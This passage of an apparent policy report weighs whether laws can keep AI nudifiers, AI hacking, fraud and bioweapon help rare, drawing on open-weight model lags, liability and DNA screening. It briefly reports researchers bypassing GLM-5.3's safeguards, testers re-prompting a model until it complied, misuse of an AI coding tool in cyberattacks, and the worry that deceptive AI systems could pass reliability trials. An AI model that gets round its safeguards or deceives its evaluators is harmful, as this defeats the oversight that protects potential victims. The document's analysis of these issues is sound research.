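The websites have lasted better. On the morning the EU ban began, Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited nudifiers still accessible in Germany and Italy. Testers gave ten sites an AI-made picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects only real, identifiable people. But most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to confirm consent, which is unlikely to count as an adequate safeguard.

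One morning is too early to judge the ban, especially since regulators may not have been ready. In mid-2026, a national regulator told Tech Policy Press that officials had not settled how to divide enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). Britain was slow too. The Home Office published its police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15, three and a half months after the offence took effect.

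Traffic figures look like a trend but come from different lists of sites:

- In October 2025, ten leading nudifiers had more than 10 million visits, according to Indicator.
- From December 2025 to February 2026, ISD's ten busiest sites averaged about 54 million visits a month.
- In October 2026, Mantzarlis counted more than 38 million visits to the most popular nudifiers, including 6.3 million from the EU.

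ISD's list was broader, which may explain why its figure is the highest. Only Indicator compared the same sites over time, and it found that traffic rose 4% in the six months to October 2025. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law during that period, but its removal duty had not begun and it barely applies to the apps, so the rise is weak evidence about the Act's effect.

A 2024 experiment is a better test of the removal duty. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-made nude images of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of those reported as nudity within three weeks. X risked liability if it ignored a copyright notice, whereas its nudity policy was voluntary. The 48-hour duty gives victims power closer to a copyright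 owner's, and researchers could repeat the experiment to see whether X now responds to nudity reports.

Lawsuits and the loss of a supplier have removed particular sites. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudifiers, and the total has since risen to 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). By mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. In May 2025 the best-known website for sharing deepfake pornography closed after a supplier permanently withdrew its service. Indicator considers the closure progress against the spread of the images, but found that making them was as easy as ever.

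### How many people are affected

Nobody has reliable figures over time for how many people make these images or are harmed by them. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets of deepfake nudes, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers*. Only about 2% of the young people Thorn surveyed said they had made one, though some would not have admitted it. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them before they turned 18. The gap between 6% and 20% is too large to come from national differences alone, and probably reflects how the surveys found people and worded the questions. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimates that up to 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims.

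The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and has them removed, found more AI-made images of this kind in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to press coverage listed with IWF's *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps*. These images come from many kinds of tool, and the count depends on how hard IWF searches.

### How the case scores

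Victims of fake sexual images find out more often than the targets of wiretaps do, because many users want them to. ISD studied about 110,000 posts from more than 30 platforms and concluded that the wish to humiliate or control women was at least as important a motive as sexual gratification. One person wanted to leak a fake nude into a woman's group chat to amuse himself during her breakdown. But victims have almost no way to discover an image that its maker never shares, so the British offence of creating such images will mostly catch people who also share them.

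The maker of a fake nude is easiest to trace when tracing matters most to the victim. If the image circulates within one school, there are few suspects, but if an anonymous forum user made it from an Instagram photograph, it could have come from anywhere. Teenagers and anonymous strangers rarely have money to pay damages, so private suits will not help these victims the way class actions helped people whose faces Facebook had scanned.

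Demand is strong, and the most harmful users lack good legal substitutes. Pornography and AI images of invented people are legal and nearly free, and they should satisfy someone who only wants sexual pictures, but they are useless to someone who wants to degrade a particular woman.

Vendors are the most promising target. If an operator earns $420,000 a year, about a 1% annual chance of a €35 million fine would make the expected fine match its revenue. But an operator hiding behind a Belize company will never pay that much, so the realistic threat is losing its host, its payment firm and its place in search results. The same weakness let phone spyware sellers stay online, but nudifiers are more exposed in that they generate images on servers and need continuous access to well-known companies. When ISD asked six leading chatbots for a list of nudifiers, all six refused, while the first page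 of results on each of three search engines linked to such apps. Search companies could easily refuse as well.

Removing the apps from app stores, advertising and search results therefore looks achievable, and the app stores have already done much of it, but removing the capability itself does not look achievable. ISD describes forum users who make the images on their own computers with free software, paying nobody and using no website that a regulator could block. They are probably few compared with the commercial sites' millions of visitors, because the software takes more effort, but they also fulfil requests for others. Model-hosting sites reduce that effort. The Next Web reports that AI Forensics audited image tools on one leading site and found that only 3% checked their own output, although the site's rules ban non-consensual sexual images.

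The value of the narrower goal depends on how many users would take that extra trouble. A teenager acting on impulse probably would not if searches and app stores turned up nothing, but a man obsessed with an ex-girlfriend might. Researchers could begin to measure this by tracking a fixed list of sites each month and comparing visits from the EU with visits from countries without a ban. They would also need to count requests on forums, where displaced users might go. If EU visits fell by half over 2027 while visits elsewhere held steady and forum requests did not jump, the ban would be working. If American visits instead rose by as much as EU visits fell, that would suggest Europeans were disguising their location.

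## Dangerous AI capabilities measured against the conditions

Nudifier sites are hard to eliminate partly because they run on models that anyone can download. Some models that can break into computers can now be downloaded too. The three AI capabilities that most worry governments and developers are hacking, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and carrying out large-scale fraud or impersonation.

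Whether the law could keep these capabilities rare depends largely on where the model runs. A *hosted model* runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud firm, and customers use it online through an account. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

### How far open-weight models trail

The strongest models are hosted, and only about five companies develop them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A ban would normally be easier to enforce against so few companies, but open-weight developers are not far behind.

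*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag in general ability of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best open-weight model 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American one 177 days behind. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open-weight developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.

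The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, measures hacking ability separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these networks as a hosted model almost seven months older.

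CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Three organisations using different tests have now all found a lag of four to seven months.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

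In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public but gave access to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

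Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights because, as *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports, the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Anyone could download the weights on August 28. Less than five months passed between the restricted model and the downloadable one, and Z.ai's two-week delay accounts for about a tenth of that time.

GLM-5.3 is probably not as good as Mythos Preview. Lee and Barry estimate that it matches the best hosted models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 slightly outscores two leading hosted models at finding flaws but trails them at exploiting flaws. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries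 out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues, who compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

However, a model doesn't have to be the most capable to do damage. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In a controlled test reported in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 used such fixes for Firefox to produce working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

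Running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, about as much as seven of the best gaming graphics cards combined. Smaller models catch up later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. At that pace, a model comparable to Mythos Preview would run on one card by about April 2027. The real delay may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, and a model that scores well on tests may still fail at a long attack. In the meantime, anyone without the hardware can rent it.

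### Copying by distillation

A company can copy some of a stronger model's ability without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers, a method called *distillation*. In 2023 a Stanford team did this for less than $600, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that year, Berkeley researchers found that such cheap copies reproduced the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge. Larger efforts have done better, especially with answers that spell out the reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used outputs from its own best model to train much smaller ones that were good at mathematics.

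Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had distilled its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could easily exceed, so detecting the copying requires looking at many accounts together. Anthropic had a commercial reason to publicise the accusation, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the copying shortened the lag.

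Distilling a model for this purpose breaks the developer's terms of service, but an American firm will struggle to enforce a contract against a competitor in China. Restricting access works better, because a company has to query a model to copy its answers. Since access to Mythos Preview is restricted, distillation from it is an unlikely source of GLM-5.3's hacking skill. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* credits all the gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a large body of text.

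### Safeguards after release

The developer of a hosted model can screen requests, watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added screening and monitoring to GLM-5.3 and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring. The trained refusals stay in the weights, but AISI says that people with access to them can often reverse such training easily.

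Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Developers may have more success by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In 2025 researchers from AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI did this with text about dangerous biology. The model still lacked the knowledge after far more retraining than other safeguards had survived, though it could use such information when somebody supplied it. This approach suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is a fairly narrow body of text, but it would not work well for hacking, which is mostly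 ordinary programming. Z.ai reports in its model card that as post-training grew, GLM-5.3's "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

### Control of computing power

Governments may find it easier to control the chips that train models than the models themselves. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

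In practice the chips have been harder to track. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, though he had earlier told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

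Better training methods weaken this control even if every chip is accounted for. Several laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold is 10^25 for the EU's strictest duties and 10^26 in California. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today, then at that rate it would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds, in three.

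The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing as companies spend more on training. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it limits how many models are covered but exempts new models as capable as the ones that prompted the rule.

A further weakness is that a model can become more capable without a new base model. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a regulator who measured only the computing power used to train that base model would have seen no change. Yet by Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 between the two, and CAISI scored it at 32%.

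Controlling chips therefore probably delays dangerous capabilities without preventing them. It affects the first company to train a model of a given ability more than the users who run a copy later. *The Closing Window* warned that once such models exist, even small clusters would need monitoring.

### What developers can see

Every customer of a hosted model has an account, and the developer can usually see what the customer asked. Leading developers look for misuse and publish some of what they find. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. That November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a few. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) treats this campaign as the point when AI went from assisting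 hackers to doing most of the work. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024.

These reports show that developers can detect misuse and have a motive to look for it, which prosecutors under the 1934 wiretapping law lacked. But in both of Anthropic's cases, the attackers had already broken into some of their targets. Like AT&T's count of wiretaps, the reports include only what employees happened to find, so they can't show what share of misuse goes undetected. Each developer also chooses which cases to publish.

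Accounts also identify users less reliably than addresses identify shops, because attackers can give false names and pay with stolen cards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using their best hacking models. Registration makes tracing easier, but a foreign intelligence agency has little to fear from an American court even if investigators identify it. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts and warn its targets, which made the group's work harder but did not punish its members.

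Someone who carries out an attack with a downloaded model at home leaves no record with the developer, so only the victim or the victim's security firm can notice it. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). People who run a downloaded model on rented computers are easier to identify because the cloud firm has their billing details, but the firm normally doesn't read what they do.

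### Laws and bills

Existing laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to write and publish safety plans, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus. Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

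| Measure | Status on December 5, 2026 | Main requirement | Consequence for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, starts January 2027 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
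| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent evaluation, no binding safety standards | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Safety standards, with government evaluators inside firms | Blocked releases, and liability to third parties |

The fines in the two state laws are small. The main duties in both laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a covered firm's revenue. In both states the attorney general enforces the law and victims can't sue under it. The same applies to the Texas face-data law, which nobody used for thirteen years.

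Ordinary negligence law still applies, but a victim would have to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, and a criminal's intervening deliberate act often defeats such claims. The SAFE AI Act would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That wording may not cover most of the misuse discussed here, because it fits a model that attacks somebody unprompted better than one that follows a criminal's instructions.

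The three federal proposals are recent, and none of their current versions would override stronger state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also sought uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind hosted models in hacking ability, they would by then have matched the best hosted model available when the law passed, and probably one or two later generations.

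### Can damages deter a catastrophe?

Liability deters a firm only up to the value of what it owns. Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so any precaution that removes the risk for less than that is worth taking. But a developer with $20 billion in assets can't lose more than that. Even if a court were certain to hold it responsible, its expected liability would be $20 million, so it would lose money by spending $50 million on such a precaution.

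A firm worth trillions could pay for the damage, and smaller harms are affordable for less wealthy firms too. Any leading developer could easily cover a hospital's losses from a single break-in. For catastrophes, lawmakers could penalise carelessness before any harm occurs, as the proposed release approvals would, or require insurance. American nuclear plant operators must buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund. Insurers now seem reluctant to provide such cover for AI, since the industry has drafted standard exclusions for generative AI.

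The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. It criticizes the blueprint it reviewed for including liability as a principle with no details of how it would work.

### Liability and publishers of open weights

Suing the publisher of an open-weight model is harder, because local use leaves no record and the victim may be unable to show which model the attacker ran. If someone had also retrained the model, the publisher would blame the retraining.

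European law reaches publishers to some extent. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its duties, but not those it classes as posing systemic risk. From December 9, 2026, an EU directive also holds software makers liable, without proof of fault, when their defective products injure individuals, damage their property or cause them to lose data. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may not qualify for that exemption, and courts will have to decide.

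American rules are easiest to enforce against American publishers, but Raschka's figures suggest that restricting those publishers would achieve little. If every American firm stopped publishing weights, the lag would still be 93 days, because the best downloadable model is Chinese. If Chinese firms stopped instead, the lag would rise to 177 days. A plaintiff who won damages against a Chinese developer in California would have to collect them in China, where courts have rarely enforced American judgments. Regulators could more easily order American websites to remove the weights, but that would not recall copies people already had or stop foreign sites from hosting them. Z.ai's two-week delay, though, shows that Chinese developers do respond to some pressure or concern about safety.

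American restrictions have so far applied mainly to hosted models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk do not cover open-weight models. In June 2026 the US government limited access to two of Anthropic's hosted models to American citizens. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later. Foreign customers who lost access could therefore download an alternative, much as customers turned to foreign firms when the US restricted encryption exports in the 1990s.

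### Lawful demand for the same skill

Hacking models score worst on the demand condition, because defenders use them too. A company has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and often has to demonstrate an attack before anyone will treat the flaw as urgent. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and argues that small security teams should have tools that Anthropic reserves for selected partners. Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replies that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

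So many critical software flaws became public in October 2026 that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has argued for open models, asked whether he had underestimated their cyber risks. He thought the strain on emergency responders could be a sign that the system was working. The number of flaws disclosed isn't enough to answer his question, since both defenders and attackers look for them.

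Low cost adds to the demand. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Lawful customers have good reason to choose the cheaper models, so far more people than just hackers would oppose a ban on publishing them.

Fraud has a similar problem, because the skills it requires are persuasive writing, translation and voice imitation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Fraudsters don't need a frontier model for this, and voice-copying software has been free to download for years, so controls on leading developers would do little. Fraud is already illegal, but many fraudsters work from abroad under false names, as robocallers do. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill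 aimed specifically at AI impersonation, had not moved past introduction by August 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Biological weapons are different because hardly anyone wants one. Vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge, but they are relatively few and work for institutions that a developer can check. A developer that hosts its model can therefore refuse the public and make exceptions for these researchers. It is less clear how much AI helps a would-be attacker. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a new model would significantly help people with basic scientific training. The research group Active Site then ran a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks of laboratory work. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The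 trial used models from mid-2025, and today's are much stronger, so it is weak evidence about 2026. There is less public evidence about chemical weapons.

### A scorecard

The table scores each capability on the conditions used to compare the fifteen earlier bans. The scores are judgements, and those for weapons are based on the least evidence.

| Capability | Victim notices | Offender traceable | Solvent defendants | Few vendors | Separable product | Strong demand | Lawful substitute | Prospect of staying rare |
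|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons help, hosted | Perhaps too late | Often, by account | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No | Vetted research access | Good |
| Weapons help, open-weight | Perhaps too late | Rarely | Few in reach | No | Only if untrained on it | No | Vetted research access | Rests on weak demand |
| Hacking, hosted | Often | Account yes, person less so | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Authorised testing | Fair |
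| Hacking, open-weight | Often | Rarely | Few in reach | No | No | Yes | Authorised testing | Poor |
| Fraud, hosted | After the loss | Account yes, person less so | Yes | No | No | Yes | Honest selling | Poor |
| Fraud, open-weight | After the loss | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Yes | Honest selling | Poor |

AI help with weapons meets the conditions best, but the reason has little to do with law. Very few people would make a biological weapon even if nothing stopped them, so a low number of attacks is weak evidence that the controls work. It is also weak evidence that the risk is acceptable, since one attack could kill a great many people.

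The fair rating for hosted hacking models holds only while they stay ahead of downloadable ones. A developer can restrict a new model to registered users, watch their accounts and ban those who misuse it, but these controls lose much of their value once people can download a comparable model. Defenders can use the interval to fix flaws, and Anthropic's partners found thousands during theirs. But users remain vulnerable until they install the update, and the Firefox test shows that attackers can work from the published fix before then.

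## When rare use is still too much

A ban on wiretapping succeeds if tapping is rare, because each illegal tap harms only a few people. Several hundred taps a year would still leave almost everyone's calls private. A ban on AI help with mass-casualty weapons has to meet a stricter test, because one successful attack could do more harm than all illegal wiretaps since 1968 combined.

### How many failures a ban can afford

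Suppose 10 million people have access to a capability and one in 100,000 would misuse it. That makes 100 would-be offenders, and a law that stops 99% of them leaves one. If the capability is wiretapping, that offender listens to somebody's calls and perhaps does $50,000 of damage. If it is making a contagious pathogen, that offender might start an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. The law works equally well in both cases, but the epidemic does 20 million times as much harm.

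One is also the average number who get through. If each of the 100 independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. To cut that to about 10%, the law would have to stop 99.9% of them. Even at that rate, if 100 new would-be offenders appeared every year, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be 63%. Few if any of the fifteen bans compared earlier stopped 99.9% of the people who wanted to break them.

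Bertrand Russell made the same point about nuclear war when he told the House of Lords in 1945 that "it is not enough to make war rare" (quoted in EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*).

### Intent, skill and materials

All these inputs are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. Intent may be the hardest to estimate. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. The table shows how the chance of at least one success changes with the share of people who would try.

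| Share who would misuse it | Would-be offenders among 10 million | Chance of a success if the law stops 99% | Chance of a success if the law stops 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

Most people who want to commit mass murder also lack the skill. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway instead, killing more than a dozen people. AI might have supplied some of the knowledge the cult lacked, though the trial with 153 novices found no such benefit from mid-2025 models.

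Besides knowledge, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Suppose that one in ten of the 100 would-be offenders persists, one in ten of those obtains the materials, and one in ten of those succeeds in the laboratory. The expected number of attacks is then 0.1 without a law, and 0.001 with a law that stops 99% of them. If each share is one in two, the numbers are 12.5 and 0.125. Nobody has good estimates of these shares, and better AI could raise several of them at once.

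### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. A government ban on nuclear physics would not have stopped other scientists from rediscovering how to build one, and pieces of glass would have remained everywhere even if governments had confiscated it. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed even in an optimistic version of this history.

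His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question and argues only that nobody should be confident it is false.

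The number of failures a society can survive depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who can build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that scenario. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

Punishment can't solve this problem, since some attackers don't care if they are caught. Bostrom thinks persuasion would also help little. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to commit mass destruction would cut the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how powerful a future weapon might be. Civilisation might fall to one attacker or survive thousands, and he treats each tenfold range in between as roughly equally likely to contain the number needed to destroy it. Halving the number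 of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a tenfold step, which gives his figures if the range covers three to six steps. By the same reasoning, a ban that stopped 99% of attackers would lower the number by two steps and remove between a third and two-thirds of the risk.

The general remedy Bostrom describes is surveillance intense enough to stop attacks while they are being prepared. In his example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious. Because everyone would be recorded, such a system would end the suppression of sound recording. He deliberately leaves aside the arguments against it, including that a government with that much power could itself become a catastrophe and that heavy policing might create more people who want to attack it.

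In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that nobody has shown him data in which small groups can do more damage over time, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. The lack of a trend is good evidence against claims that the danger is already growing, but weaker evidence about a technology that does not exist yet, since a danger can stay small for decades and then grow quickly, as automatic fire from converted pistols did.

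AI Impacts raises a related worry about AI systems that are dangerous even without a human attacker. Two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so a rule that prevents most plants from being built removes most of the risk. But a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, and then regulation as strict as that of nuclear power would not be enough.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call that risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it to be zero. They argue that companies would not let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable on smaller ones. But a deceptive system could pass those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can manage.

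### Denying access or building defences

If one attack is too many, an obvious policy is to keep dangerous models away from nearly everyone. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, argued for this in 2025. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) summarises their plan, in which governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect model weights from theft, and technical safeguards would make models less useful to attackers.

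Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that even a single attack could be catastrophic, but she thinks long-term denial would fail. A rule about the most advanced models can focus on a few enormous computing clusters, but one about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, has to cover more and more people because the ability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

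She would use the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences. For biology these might include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She supports keeping new models private for a while to lengthen the buffer, but concedes that it may still be too short, especially if AI advances quickly.

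Later evidence makes that concession look important. Open-weight models now trail hosted ones in hacking by only four to seven months, and governments usually take longer than that to build anything. The new American policy on DNA orders was due in August 2025 and takes full effect 26 months later, in October 2027. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) argues that the American system can't detect or respond to some classes of biological threat at all.

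Narayanan and Kapoor object to denial more strongly than Toner does. They argue that many organisations publish their training methods, well-funded groups can afford the computing power, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. A single leak of a model's weights would also defeat denial. They prefer to restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which would work equally well whether attackers learned from AI or the internet.

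In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that controls would have to keep growing to stay effective, until governments were licensing model releases and restricting open weights. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders extra time, and that building defences requires action from many agencies and institutions, which the American government has been bad at organising. Some weapons specialists have also lost faith in denying access to the technology. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that misuse became undetectable once capable models could run on local hardware, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) favours separate rules for each sector.

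Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software, where tools that find flaws automatically have been free for years and have helped defenders more than attackers. That record is less reassuring about biology, where a vaccine can take months to develop and distribute. But their argument about physical steps is stronger for biology than for hacking, which needs no special materials. Denying access therefore seems more worthwhile for help with biological weapons, which few people want for lawful reasons, than for help with hacking, where the better response is faster defences.

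Supporters of both policies could also combine them. If access controls, checks on materials and police work each independently stopped 90% of attackers, only one in 1,000 would get past all three, or an average of 0.1 out of 100. But if two of those 100 were trained biologists who could defeat every control, both would get through. Layers of control therefore work best against novices, who are also the people AI would help most.

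### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Bostrom suggested that making DNA is one physical step where control might work. Biologists often need DNA made to order, and many buy it online from specialised companies. He proposed that a few closely monitored providers should do all such work, so that not just anybody could buy a machine to make DNA.

DNA synthesis companies are more promising targets for regulation than sellers of phone spyware. Most are identifiable businesses, and nearly all their customers are legitimate researchers, so they lose little business by refusing the rest. The printer makers who agreed to block copies of banknotes were in a similar position. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group formed in 2009, have long checked customers and compared their orders with lists of dangerous sequences. Until recently, such screening was voluntary under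 American rules.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with approved software, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the software and the suppliers. Grant recipients who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

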